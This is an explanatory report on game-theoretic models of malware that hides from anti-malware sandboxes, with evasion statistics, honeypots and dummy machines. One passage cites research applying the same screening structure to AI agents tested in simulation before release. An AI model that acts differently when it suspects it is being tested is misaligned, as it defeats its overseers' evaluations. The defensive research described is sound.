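# Decoy machines and sandboxes in security games: when cheap virtual honeypots protect against malware

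## What are sandboxes, honeypots and dummy machines?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords, spying on a computer's user or letting in other attackers. Anti-malware programs try to stop it, and some run a suspect program in a sandbox, a contained, simulated computer, to see what it does. Some malware authors therefore write programs that do no harm while they seem to be in a sandbox. Defenders can also set out decoys, computers that look real but have no user, for attackers to find or to count among their possible victims. Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the others do, can help show whether cheap decoys make sandboxes work better.

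Suppose an accounts clerk opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice but contains a program for stealing passwords. The anti-malware software on the clerk's computer does not recognise the program, so it first runs it in a sandbox. If the program begins to steal at once, the software blocks it and the passwords are safe. If the program does nothing suspicious, the software lets it run on the real computer. However, the sandbox may look just like the real computer from inside, in which case a program that waits in the sandbox will also wait on the real computer and never steal anything.

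The malware's author writes a rule in advance for when the program attacks and when it hides, and the rule may include an element of chance. In *Anti-Malware Sandbox Games*, Sikdar, Ruan and colleagues (2022) modeled this as a mathematical game between the malware's author and the anti-malware developer. To their knowledge, it was the first such model of sandboxing.

### Why security software runs suspect programs

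An older method is to scan a file without running it and compare its code with a list of known malicious programs. This works well against programs already on the list, but many new ones appear every day. *The number of the year* (2025), from the security company Kaspersky, reports that the company's products detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before. The testing institute AV-TEST registers over 450,000 new malicious or potentially unwanted programs a day, according to its statistics page *Malware*. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Kaspersky counts what its own products caught, while AV-TEST counts only new programs and includes some that are more nuisance than attack. AV-TEST adds that many samples are active only briefly, so a program may no longer be a threat by the time it is listed.

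Sikdar and colleagues recount that malware authors also write programs that alter their own code while running, so that a scan for known malicious code misses them. Behaviour is harder to disguise than code, since a password stealer must at some point try to get the passwords. Anti-malware developers therefore began to run suspect programs in sandboxes and compare the programs' behaviour with a list of known bad behaviours.

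Malware writers responded to sandboxes by having their programs examine their surroundings before doing anything incriminating. Simulated computers seldom match real ones perfectly, and there is an extensive research literature on telling the two apart. A program that detects the difference can act benignly in the sandbox and maliciously outside it. A better simulation removes some of these clues, but the anti-malware developer must still decide what to do against a malware writer who studies the product and adapts, which is the problem the game models.

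### The machines

*Sandbox*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term more broadly than this report does, for a tightly controlled environment in which an untrusted program gets only the permissions it needs. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page and usually could not reach the user's files. That kind of sandbox protects the user while the program does its job, and nobody needs to watch it. An anti-malware sandbox also contains the program, but its purpose is to get the program to show what it would do on a real machine, so it has to look like one as well as be secure.

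A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Hoffman, 2011) explains how a layer of software called the hypervisor divides a physical computer's memory, storage and processing power among several "guest" operating systems and keeps them apart. Each guest behaves much as if it had a computer to itself. Companies run ordinary servers and desktops this way to get more use out of their hardware. Because many real victims of malware are therefore on virtual machines, detecting one is weaker evidence of a trap than it might seem.

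A honeypot is a monitored machine with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is a sign of an attack. *Honeypots* (Spitzner, 2003) gives a standard definition, a resource whose "value lies in unauthorized or illicit use". Suppose the accounts office adds a file server that no employee has any reason to open. Anyone who tries to log in has either made a mistake or is an intruder. Honeypots therefore raise very few false alarms. In Spitzner's illustration, a honeypot raises ten alerts a day where a conventional system would raise ten thousand. Honeypots also let the defender notice new attacks. *A Virtual Honeypot Framework* (Provos, 2004) contrasts them with systems that check network traffic for the signatures of known attacks, which often miss attacks that were unknown when the defender installed the system. But a honeypot can detect only attackers who make contact with it, so an intruder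 who goes straight to the real file server leaves no trace on the fake one.

Honeypots differ in how much they let an intruder do. A low-interaction honeypot imitates a few services, such as a login page, without giving the intruder a complete system to take over. It is easy to run and fairly safe, but it records little, and a skilled attacker can eventually recognize it as a decoy. A high-interaction honeypot offers a full operating system that the intruder can break into and control. The defender learns far more from it, including attack methods they did not anticipate, but risks the intruder using the machine to attack others. Honeyd, written by Provos, is a low-interaction honeypot that can answer from a single host for thousands of network addresses where no computer exists. Provos adds that physical honeypots are costly to install and maintain, which is why defenders who want many decoys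 use virtual ones.

A dummy machine is a virtual machine without sandbox protection, made to look like a real user's computer. Sikdar and colleagues propose such machines as a possible application of their model, to "superficially" raise the number of computers without the anti-malware program. In the accounts office, the dummies might be fifty simulated desktops that resemble the clerks' own and have no security software. Their only purpose is to be counted as possible victims by the malware author, so the defender does not have to watch them or learn anything from them.

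The same simulated desktop could therefore serve any of these purposes, depending on how the defender uses it. A sandbox inspects a program before it reaches a real computer, a honeypot waits for an attacker to come to it, and a dummy machine adds to the number of apparent victims. A dummy machine has no effect on a malware author who never looks at that number, or who can identify the dummies and exclude them.

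"Decoy" is the general word for honeypots and dummy machines, though not every writer uses it that way. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) uses it only for fakes that hide the real thing among them, and classes honeypots separately because defenders design them to attract attention. Provos calls a honeypot a kind of network decoy. The broader usage is more convenient here because a dummy machine fits neither of the narrower descriptions well.

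### The vocabulary of the game

A *player* is anyone whose decisions the game includes. The sandbox game has two players, the anti-malware developer and the malware author. It does not include the decisions of the clerk who opened the attachment, so the clerk is not a player.

A *payoff* is a number that measures how well a player has done. In the model of Sikdar and colleagues, the malware author's payoff is the expected fraction of all real machines that the malware successfully attacks. The anti-malware developer's payoff is the expected fraction that are defended and escape attack. A defended machine is a real one on which the anti-malware program runs suspect programs in a sandbox first. Suppose there are ten computers, six of them defended, and the malware harms one of the six and three of the other four. The author's payoff is 0.4 and the developer's is 0.5, because the undefended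 computer that the malware spared counts for neither player. One player's gain is therefore not always the other's loss. The developer's payoff does not fall when malware harms a computer that does not run its product, so it describes a company's commercial interest fairly well but not the public's interest.

Sikdar and colleagues describe a *strategy*, or complete plan, in terms of *environment types*. A machine's environment type is everything a program running on it can observe about it. A sandbox and a real machine can have the same type, in which case malware has to treat them alike. The malware's strategy gives each type an *attack probability*, ρ, the chance that the malware attacks there instead of hiding. The developer's strategy, π, gives the probability that the sandbox on a given real machine imitates each possible type.

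Both plans may be *randomised strategies*, which leave part of the decision to chance. A developer might toss a coin to decide which of two common laptops the sandbox imitates, so that the malware author cannot learn which one to be wary of. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (MacQueen and Wright, 2020) applies the idea to an organisation that cannot afford to run every detection tool. If it always runs the same few, attackers will find out and use malware that those tools miss, so it has to choose its tools at random.

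A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If every sandbox imitated a model of computer that nobody owns any more, the malware author's best response would be to write malware that hides on that model and attacks on all the others. The author would lose no victims, and the sandboxes would catch nothing.

*Commitment* means that one player fixes its strategy first and the other sees it before choosing. An anti-malware developer has to commit, because it installs its product on customers' machines and a malware author can obtain a copy and study how it makes its sandboxes. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds. Pawlick and colleagues note that security models often make the defender the leader, on the assumption that the attacker will observe the defence and react to it.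 The alternative is a game in which each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

Sikdar and colleagues divide their game into three stages. The developer commits to a way of generating sandboxes. The malware author observes this method and chooses the probabilities with which the malware attacks or hides in the sandbox. If the malware gets through, it runs on the real machine with the same probabilities. It cannot switch to a bolder plan after leaving the sandbox, because it may have no way to tell that it has left.

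The follower can exploit whatever the leader has done, but the leader can choose its strategy with that response in mind. The usual way to solve such a game is to work backwards, finding the follower's best response to every strategy the leader might adopt and then picking the leader's strategy that does best against those responses. In symbols, the developer looks for the π and ρ that maximise its own payoff u_AM(π, ρ), on the condition that ρ maximises the malware author's payoff u_M(π, ρ) for that π. If several values of ρ give the malware author the same maximum payoff, this formulation selects the one that is best for the developer, which is slightly optimistic.

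The result is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a pair of plans in which each player's choice is the best available at every point the game could reach, even those it never reaches. This rules out empty threats. For example, an author might announce that the malware will hide everywhere, whatever the developer does, to persuade the developer that sandboxes are a waste of money. In a subgame perfect equilibrium the developer ignores this threat, because once the developer's choice is fixed, the author would do better to attack somewhere.

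### Two ways a decoy can help

A decoy can make attacking unprofitable. Spitzner writes that an attacker who knows an organisation uses honeypots, but not which machines they are, may leave it alone for fear of being caught. Attacking a real machine brings a gain, while attacking a honeypot brings a loss, perhaps of time, anonymity or a method that the defender can now recognise. If there are enough honeypots among the machines, the attacker's best response is to stay away.

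A decoy can also make hiding unprofitable, so that the malware attacks and the sandbox catches it. Suppose a hundred computers look alike to a piece of malware and ten of them are defended. Malware that always hides harms none of them. Malware that always attacks harms the ninety undefended computers but not the other ten, because their sandboxes catch it. The malware's author therefore gains more by attacking, which protects the ten defended computers, but only because the other ninety are open to attack. If the idea works, dummy machines would provide some of this incentive with simulated computers. They add to the victims that an author expects to lose by hiding, and an attack on one of them harms nobody.

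Sikdar and colleagues compare their dummy machines with honeypots "at a high level", but the two share little beyond the use of fake computers. In their model, an attacker who is caught loses only the machine that the sandbox was guarding, so nothing could deter the attacker altogether. Dummy machines work when malware attacks without hesitation, whereas honeypots deter attackers by making them cautious. A dummy that a malware author took for a honeypot could even do harm by encouraging the caution that gets malware past a sandbox.

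## How does malware behave when it suspects it is being watched?

The sandbox game assumes that malware can attack on one computer and hide on another, depending on what it finds there. Real malware does this. MITRE ATT&CK's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes programs that check for signs of a virtual machine or sandbox and, if they find any, shut down or conceal their main functions. Some check before installing the later parts of an attack, which keeps analysts from obtaining those parts.

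Chen, Andersen and colleagues (2008), in *Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware*, tested a variant of the Storm Worm, which was spreading widely at the time, in three settings. On an ordinary Windows computer, it unpacked two files, ran one of them and disabled the firewall. In a virtual machine, it disabled the firewall but unpacked nothing. When the researchers attached a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and examining it step by step, the worm quit quickly and changed nothing.

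### How common is hiding?

Researchers can measure hiding by running the same program in several environments and comparing what it does, or by running it once and watching for known tricks.

Chen and colleagues ran 6,900 malware samples, collected between September 2006 and September 2007, for two minutes each on an ordinary computer, in a virtual machine, and on an ordinary computer with a debugger attached. They compared the actions that changed the system, such as altering files or starting other programs. They excluded samples that left incomplete records or did nothing malicious even on the ordinary computer. Of the roughly 6,200 that remained, 42.2% did less in the virtual machine or under the debugger.

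Nearly all of that figure comes from the debugger. About 40% of the samples did less with a debugger attached, but only about 4% did less in a virtual machine, and some of those had simply crashed. An anti-malware sandbox is usually a virtual machine in which nobody steps through the program by hand, so the 4% figure probably better indicates how much malware of that period hid from sandboxes. It may be too low for sandboxes whose monitoring leaves traces like a debugger's.

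Evasive programs' share of samples can also differ from their share of attacks. Chen and colleagues found 101 of their samples in the logs of a honeypot network. The 20 that did less in a virtual machine accounted for 17% of the recorded hits, and the 69 that did less under a debugger accounted for 94%. These percentages are rough because so few samples appeared in the logs, but they show that a few evasive programs can cause a large part of the damage. This matters for the sandbox game because its payoffs count machines, not programs.

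Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, built a tool that recognises 53 publicly documented ways of detecting or frustrating analysis. For the 17 that would have exposed their own set-up, the tool gives the program false answers, so malware that would otherwise quit keeps running and reveals any further checks. They used it on 183,340 Windows programs. The share of malware samples using at least one technique was 32.0% for those from 2016, 29.8% for 2018 and 40.4% for 2020. Malware from organised groups that run long, targeted campaigns was no more evasive than the rest, with 29.6% using at least one technique.

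Harmless programs use some of the same techniques. In the experiment, 8.4% of those that ran used at least one, even though the researchers had left out the four most common techniques because ordinary software uses them so often, for instance to estimate how long a task will take. When the researchers stopped feeding false answers to samples that used those four, about 92% behaved just as before, compared with only 4% to 6% for several of the other common techniques. The checks therefore range from almost no evidence of hiding to strong evidence of it.

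Nearly three-quarters of the malware also did little that affected the system before its first check and became much more active after its last one, as one would expect of a program that checks its surroundings before attacking.

Checks for virtual machines became less common over the five years. Maffia and colleagues report that about 80% of recent samples used a trick against debuggers and about 20% looked for a virtual machine. These must be shares of the evasive samples, since only 40% of all samples used any evasion technique. Roughly 8% of all malware from 2020 would then have looked for a virtual machine. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that this is because companies now run many of their servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoids them gives up valuable victims. Dummy machines are supposed to create the same incentive.

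Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware*, found that the prevalence of evasive samples rose only slightly over ten years, by 12%, while the techniques changed a good deal. Picus Labs, a security research group, analysed more than 1.1 million malicious files in 2025. According to Hive Security, sandbox evasion ranked fourth among the techniques in that year's ranking and was present in 21.64% of samples. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports that Picus also saw 38% less encryption of victims' data, the usual method of ransomware, and a surge in techniques for avoiding detection. An attacker who means to stay on a computer for months has more to lose from early detection than one who locks the files and demands money the same day.

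The 40% and 22% figures measure different things, so they don't show a decline. Maffia and colleagues counted tricks against debuggers and other analysis tools, while Picus used a narrower category for sandboxes and virtual machines. Definitions made an even greater difference in older work. Among the estimates that Maffia and colleagues collected, one from 2009 put the share at 0.03%, because it counted only techniques aimed at one particular sandbox, and one from 2012 found tricks against virtual machines in 81.4% of samples. The larger and more recent studies suggest that between a fifth and two-fifths of malware samples check for analysis of some kind.

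When malware hides its behavior from a sandbox, the operator usually sees an empty report. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open-source sandbox produced a detailed record for 94% of samples from one family of related malware, Vidar, but for only 28% from another, DCRat, and for none of the 200 samples from a third, Phorpiex. Malware also does very little when its author's server is offline or a file it needs is missing, so an empty report does not prove that the program was hiding. For this reason, Maffia and colleagues ran their newest samples as soon as they had collected them.

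### Behaviour meant to mislead

Some malware shows analysts false information rather than just falling silent. Grooten (2014), writing for the security publication Virus Bulletin, describes research by James Wyke of the company Sophos on four such families. Much of the false information concerns the server the attacker uses to send instructions to infected computers, because defenders who learn its address can block it.

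When the downloader Andromeda detects a virtual environment, it behaves harmlessly, which hides the address of its server. Vundo, which installs unwanted advertising software, uses a decoy address. The banking malware Shylock contacts its real server, but the server replies with fake settings that would pass a casual inspection. Simda, a program that gives attackers remote access, also contacts its real server, which reveals the address to the defender but lets the attackers add the sender to a blacklist of analysts' networks.

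An empty report may at least make an analyst suspicious, but a report containing a plausible false address may lead a company to block that address and stop investigating.

Malware that hides in sandboxes can also spoil the records that defenders collect there in bulk. Many researchers use these records to train machine-learning programs to recognise malware. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, tested such detectors on both sandbox records and records that an anti-malware company had collected from its customers' computers. With 1% of harmless programs wrongly flagged in each case, the detectors caught about 95% of malware in the sandbox records and about 17% in the records from real computers.

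Hiding accounts for only part of this drop. The customers' records covered only programs that had already got past simpler defences, and allowing for that difficulty alone reduced the detectors' success to about 60%. The detectors had also learned to treat a very short record as a sign of malware. This often works in a sandbox, because malware that detects the sandbox stops early, but the same malware keeps running on a real computer, so the rule fails there.

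### The race over realism

*A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes how evasive malware and the defenses against it developed. Early evasive malware looked for obvious traces of the software that runs virtual machines, so defenders removed or disguised them. Malware authors then turned to subtler differences, such as the speed of simulated hardware, and defenders responded with better simulation or physical computers. Malware authors next began checking for signs that someone actually used the computer.

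Malware can recognise a sandbox by how unused it looks. A computer that someone has used for two years is full of old files and records of past activity, but a sandbox normally returns to the same clean state before each test so that one program can't affect the results of the next. An earlier study that Sui and colleagues cite used such signs of wear to distinguish real computers from sandboxes with about 93% accuracy. Defenders have responded by ageing their sandboxes artificially. Maffia and colleagues, for example, filled their virtual machines with documents and spreadsheets to make them look like office computers.

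Each round requires money as well as ingenuity from the defender. Physical computers are harder to detect than virtual machines, but a laboratory can't run nearly as many of them, and it needs large numbers to keep up with new malware. Chen and colleagues noted that a virtual machine would need orders of magnitude more computing power than the hardware it imitates to pass some tests of authenticity. In experiments, Sui and colleagues found that convincingly imitating a real computer's software took substantially more resources than detecting a shallow imitation.

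Malware that tests strictly for sandboxes will also avoid some real computers, and an author who adds more tests to detect better disguises will usually lose more victims. Chen and colleagues proposed exploiting this caution by making real computers look like sandboxes.

### How defenders get past the checks

*A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) describes ABLE, a system that tries to counter evasion without making the sandbox look more like a real machine. ABLE starts from the record of a program that quit early in a sandbox. A large language model looks for the decision that made the program quit and writes an instruction for the sandbox to skip it. The sandbox then runs the program again. If the program still quits, ABLE passes the failure back to the language model for another attempt.

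In tests on 334 real malware samples, ABLE got past the obstacle in 79% of cases, and nearly 30% of those successes came only after repeated attempts. It also identified the families of 47% more samples than existing analysis platforms did. Success means that a sample ran further than before, though it may still not have shown everything it can do. ABLE also relies on the sample exiting early, so it might not work on malware that keeps running harmlessly, as Andromeda does.

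Malware can stop for reasons unrelated to being watched. StealC, one of the researchers' examples, which criminals rent as a service, quits on any computer after a built-in expiry date. It also avoids computers in certain countries.

Human analysts seem to find sandbox evasion less of an obstacle than the research literature suggests. For *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experienced analysts from 15 companies about the hardest evasion technique they routinely face. Nine named obfuscation, which means scrambling code to make it hard to read, and two named sandbox evasion. Yet of the 45 research papers on countering evasion that the interviewers selected, 19 dealt with sandboxes.

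The analysts have several ways to study a program that hides its behavior. They may move it to a physical computer with the same monitoring tools. Fifteen described running the program in a debugger until it stops, finding the check that stopped it, changing the value the check examines and letting the program continue. A few prefer to read the code without running it. One said that when his team finds a new trick, it tries to build a countermeasure into its sandbox so that the next analyst doesn't have to deal with it.

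This works for experts who can spend hours on one program, but the anti-malware software on an accounts clerk's computer has to judge an attachment without their help. The interviews show that skilled people can defeat hiding in a particular case, but not how well automatic sandboxes do. Even the experts wanted sandboxes that run for longer and explore more of a program's possible behaviour. One pointed out that a sandbox that watches for only four minutes would miss later stages of an attack that arrive after four days.

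### What a model can assume

It is therefore realistic for a model to let malware adapt its behaviour to its environment. But a choice between attacking and hiding simplifies what real malware does. The Storm Worm variant disabled the firewall in the virtual machine but held back the rest of its behaviour, and a program that shows an analyst a decoy address is not simply attacking or hiding.

It is less clear whether malware authors randomize their malware's behavior, as the game allows them to. Kaya and colleagues note that two records of the same malware from different computers often have little in common, but differences between the computers could explain that as easily as deliberate randomization.

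Sikdar and colleagues also assume in their model that every defended machine tests a suspect program in a sandbox before running it. Kaya and colleagues say the delay would be unacceptable on users' own computers, where security products have to judge a program by what it does as it runs. The assumption fits a company that can hold an email attachment for a few minutes better than a person at home who has just opened a file.

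The boldest assumption is that a sandbox and a real computer can have the same environment type. If malware can find even one reliable difference, the sandbox has its own type, and the malware's author can make it hide there and attack everywhere else. Most clues also appear on some real computers, so a malware author usually has to act on suspicion. Theories of imperfect disguise cover that case. Perfect imitation is still a useful starting point because it gives the sandbox the best possible disguise. If malware can defeat a sandbox even then, a better disguise will not help.

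## How well can sandboxes protect when every machine has them?

If anti-malware software runs on every computer, and its sandboxes look exactly like the computers they guard, it can protect three-quarters of those computers but no more. Malware can always harm the other quarter, in effect by tossing a coin each time it runs and attacking only on heads. Sikdar and colleagues proved both parts of this result using little more than school algebra.

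### The game in symbols

In the model, each real machine has an environment type. For each type r, e_r is the fraction of all real machines that are of that type, and d_r is the fraction that are of that type and defended. The coverage D is the sum of the d_r. In an office with 40 laptops and 60 desktops, where every machine except ten of the laptops is defended, e is 0.4 for laptops and 0.6 for desktops, d is 0.3 and 0.6, and D is 0.9.

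The developer's strategy π sets the probability π^r_m that the sandbox on a real machine of type r imitates type m. Sikdar and colleagues call an anti-malware program "naïve" if it uses the same probabilities on every machine, and "sophisticated" if it can adapt them to the machine it is guarding. The malware's author sees π before choosing an attack probability ρ_m for each type m. Malware that gets through the sandbox runs on the real machine.

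Malware observes only the environment type, so it must use the same ρ_m in a sandbox of type m as on a real machine of type m. Sandboxes work only if this restriction holds. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give a well-known case where it failed. Some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests, which in the model means that the test had its own type, so the cars could behave differently in the test and on the road.

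On a defended machine of type r, the sandbox imitates type m with probability π^r_m, and the malware then attacks in it with probability ρ_m. Adding up over all the types gives the chance that the sandbox catches the malware:

c_r = Σ_m π^r_m ρ_m

With probability 1 − c_r the malware gets through, and it then attacks the real machine with probability ρ_r. It therefore harms a defended machine with probability (1 − c_r)ρ_r and an undefended one with probability ρ_r. The malware author's payoff is the total over all machines:

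u_M = Σ_r [(e_r − d_r)ρ_r + d_r(1 − c_r)ρ_r]

A defended machine counts for the developer if the sandbox catches the malware, or if the malware gets through and then hides on the real machine as well:

u_AM = Σ_r d_r[c_r + (1 − c_r)(1 − ρ_r)]

(The published formula has 1 − d_r where this one has e_r − d_r, but the paper's own worked example uses e_r − d_r.)

When the developer defends every machine, d equals e and the first part of u_M disappears. Every machine then counts either for the malware's author or for the developer, so the two payoffs add up to 1. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game, because whatever one player gains the other loses. The game is no longer zero-sum when some machines are undefended, because the author can lose those victims by hiding.

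### One type of computer

Suppose every computer in the world looks the same to a program, and so does every sandbox. The malware then has a single attack probability, ρ. To harm a machine it has to hide in the sandbox, which it does with probability 1 − ρ, and then attack on the real machine, which it does with probability ρ. It succeeds with probability

ρ(1 − ρ)

Malware harms a machine only if it hides in the sandbox and then attacks once it gets out. If it attacks with probability ρ each time, it harms a fraction ρ(1 − ρ) of machines. That fraction is zero if the malware always attacks or always hides, and 9% if it attacks either nine times in ten or one time in ten. Because ρ(1 − ρ) equals 1/4 − (ρ − 1/2)², the fraction is at most a quarter, which it reaches when ρ is one half.

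Out of a hundred computers, the sandboxes then catch the malware on fifty. It gets through on the other fifty, where it hides again on twenty-five and attacks on twenty-five. So the 75% includes fifty computers where the sandbox caught the malware and twenty-five that escaped because the author, fearing the sandbox, made the malware hide some of the time. Tewolde and colleagues, who study the same structure for AI agents tested in simulation before release, call these effects screening and disciplining.

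The twenty-five computers where the malware did not attack are less safe than the fifty where the anti-malware program caught it. The malware is still on those twenty-five computers, and the program has approved it. The model ends after one run on the real machine, so it counts them as safe.

### Why the malware needs a coin

A random choice can beat a carefully considered one. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, explain why with a story about an absent-minded driver. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, the second leads home, worth 4, and missing both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he never does, but he averages 4/3 if he exits with probability one third each time.

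Malware faces the same problem as the driver. It does best if it hides the first time it runs and attacks the second, but the two occasions look the same and it keeps no memory from the sandbox. Any fixed rule makes it do the same thing both times. If it instead chooses at random each time, it has some chance of hiding first and attacking second.

The malware has to toss the coin each time it runs. Piccione and Rubinstein show that choosing at random among fixed plans in advance never beats the best fixed plan. If a malware author released a million copies, half of which always attacked and half of which always hid, the copies would harm no machines in this game, because the sandboxes would catch the first half and the second half would do nothing.

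Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a lone player can strictly gain from randomising only if it forgets. They also note that a forgetful player's payoff is a polynomial in its probabilities, with a degree no higher than the number of decisions it makes. Malware in the sandbox game decides at most twice, so ρ(1 − ρ) has no term above ρ².

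A short calculation, worked out here, suggests that the malware's plan holds up at the moment it runs, although the driver's plan is famous for seeming wrong once he is on the road. Malware that attacks half the time runs in a sandbox every time and on a real computer half the time, so two of every three runs take place in a sandbox. Attacking now succeeds only if the machine is the real computer, a chance of 1/3. Hiding now leads to a successful attack only if the machine is the sandbox, a chance of 2/3, and the malware then attacks on the real computer, a chance of 1/2, which also comes to 1/3. The malware therefore gains nothing by departing from its plan.

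### Many types of computer

Real computers differ, and the developer has to decide what each sandbox should look like. Sikdar and colleagues' answer depends on whether the program can adapt to the machine it guards.

Theorem 1 deals with the naïve program, which behaves the same way on every computer. Its best strategy is to choose sandbox types at random, in the same proportions as real machines. If 40% of computers are type A, then each sandbox should have a 40% chance of being type A, even on a type B computer.

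The proof has two steps. Since π is the same on every machine, the malware's payoff is a product:

u_M = (Σ_r e_r ρ_r)(1 − Σ_m π_m ρ_m)

The malware's payoff is the product of two factors, its average chance of attacking a real machine and its chance of getting through the sandbox. If it attacks with probability one half everywhere, the first factor is one half and the second is at least one half, whatever π the developer chooses. The malware can therefore always harm at least a quarter of machines, so sandboxes can protect at most 75%. The developer can guarantee that 75% by setting π equal to e. If the first factor is then a, the second is 1 − a, and the payoff a(1 − a) is never more than a quarter.

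Theorem 2 deals with the sophisticated program, and its advice is simpler. Each sandbox should copy the machine it runs on. The malware then meets the same type twice on every machine, and its payoff is

u_M = Σ_r e_r ρ_r(1 − ρ_r)

This is an average of terms that are each at most a quarter, so it is at most a quarter too. The first step of the earlier proof still applies, because the types it meets make no difference to malware that attacks half the time everywhere, so the answer is again 75%.

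Both theorems give the same figure because coin-tossing malware does not check its surroundings, so no disguise can affect it. The most a developer can do is make checking useless, and either strategy does that. In this model, improving a sandbox that malware can recognise every time may raise protection from nothing to three-quarters, but making it more realistic after that adds no protection.

To use the naïve strategy, a developer needs a census of the world's computers, and Sikdar and colleagues acknowledge that the maker of a commercial product may not have one. If the census is wrong, the malware can do more harm. For example, if 40% of machines are of type A and the developer imitates the two types equally often, the malware's best response is to attack on B and hide on A. It then harms 30% of machines instead of 25% (calculated here from the product formula). A program that copies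 its host needs no census, but it must convincingly copy whatever computer it runs on.

### A world with two types

Sikdar and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which 40% of machines are type A, 60% are type B, and every machine is defended. They vary what each player can do.

| What the anti-malware program can do | What the malware can do | Best sandbox strategy | Malware's best response | Machines that escape harm |
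|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate one fixed type on all machines | Always attack or always hide on each type | Imitate B | Attack on A, hide on B | 60% |
| Imitate types at random, in the same way on all machines | Always attack or always hide on each type | Imitate A 40% of the time, B 60% | Attack on A, hide on B | 76% |
| Imitate types at random, in the same way on all machines | Attack with any probability on each type | Imitate A 40% of the time, B 60% | Attack half the time on both | 75% |
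| Copy the host machine | Attack with any probability on each type | Copy the host | Attack half the time on both | 75% |

In the first case, the developer has to pick one type for all its sandboxes, and the malware's author knows which. If every sandbox imitates B, the malware does nothing on B and attacks on A. It gets through every sandbox and harms all the A machines, which are 40% of the total. If every sandbox imitates A, the malware harms the 60% that are B.

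In the second case, the developer imitates A with probability π. Malware that attacks only on A succeeds on an A machine when the sandbox there imitates B, so it harms 0.4(1 − π) of all machines. Malware that attacks only on B harms 0.6π. The developer minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, at π = 0.4. Both are then 0.24, so 76% of machines escape. The malware's author knows the odds but no longer knows which type a given sandbox will imitate, and this uncertainty raises the share of machines that escape by 16 percentage points.

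Randomising helps the malware much less. Against a developer who imitates the true proportions, the malware's payoff is a(1 − a), where a is its average chance of attacking. Without randomising, it can make a equal to 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1, so its best payoff is 0.24. Randomising lets it make a exactly 0.5, which raises the payoff to 0.25.

Randomising gains malware so little because computers are already varied. When there are many types of computer, malware could attack on a set of types that make up about half of all machines and hide on the rest. It would then harm very nearly a quarter of machines without randomising. So against a naïve program, the model's result hardly depends on whether real malware authors randomise, and there is little evidence that they do.

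Whether malware can randomize matters a great deal when the sandbox copies its host. Malware with a fixed rule for each type then does the same thing in the sandbox as on the real machine, so ρ(1 − ρ) is zero for every type and all machines escape harm. This follows from the formula in Theorem 2, although the paper's example doesn't include the case. Copying the host is therefore the better strategy against malware writers who haven't thought of randomizing, and no worse against those who have. Since any programmer can make a program draw a random number, I would not expect the advantage to last once malware writers understood the defense.

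Sikdar and colleagues make a slip in this example when they consider a developer who always imitates the most common type, against malware that can randomise. They write that the malware will attack half the time on that type and always on other types, which leaves 0.75 times the most common type's share protected, or 45% if that share is 0.6. This calculation treats every machine of another type as lost, even though the malware has to get through sandboxes on those machines too.

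The paper's own payoff formula gives the right figure. Write e for the commonest type's share and ρ for the attack probability on it. The malware gets through the sandbox with probability 1 − ρ, and it then harms a fraction eρ + (1 − e) of the machines, so its payoff is

(1 − ρ)(eρ + 1 − e)

When e is greater than one half, the share of machines harmed is largest at ρ = 1 − 1/(2e), where it equals 1/(4e). At e = 0.6, the malware attacks on the common type only one time in six and harms about 42% of machines, leaving about 58% unharmed. When e is one half or less, the malware does best by always hiding on the common type, and a fraction e of machines escapes. Protection grows with e in both cases, so the advice to imitate the most common type still holds. The 58% is slightly below the 60% in the first row of the table, as expected when the malware has an extra option.

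### Does it hurt the developer to go first?

Real malware authors study the defence before they attack, as the game assumes. *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a service that let malware developers check their programs against commercial antivirus products before releasing them. Dutch police called it one of the most widely used services of its kind, and its website now shows a seizure notice from US and Dutch authorities.

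Going first can be an advantage. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example in which a player earns 1 if both players choose at the same time, 2 if she can commit to an action in advance, and up to 2.5 if she can commit to a random mixture of actions. In zero-sum games, however, committing to a mixture neither helps nor hurts. The best mixture to announce is the same one a cautious player would use in secret.

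In the sandbox game with full coverage, too, neither side gains from knowing the other's strategy, as the proof of Theorem 1 shows. The developer can hold the malware to a quarter by imitating the true proportions, and the malware can get a quarter by tossing a coin. Both strategies work even if the other side knows them. An anti-malware company that follows the theorem therefore loses nothing when criminals reverse-engineer its product.

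The developer gets this protection only if it can randomise or can copy the host. In the first row of the table it can do neither, and it protects 60% of machines when it moves first. If the malware's author had to move first with a fixed rule, the developer would imitate a type that the malware attacks and catch it everywhere.

### How much rests on a single test

The 75% figure assumes that a suspect program runs once in a sandbox and once on the real machine, and it depends a good deal on both of those numbers.

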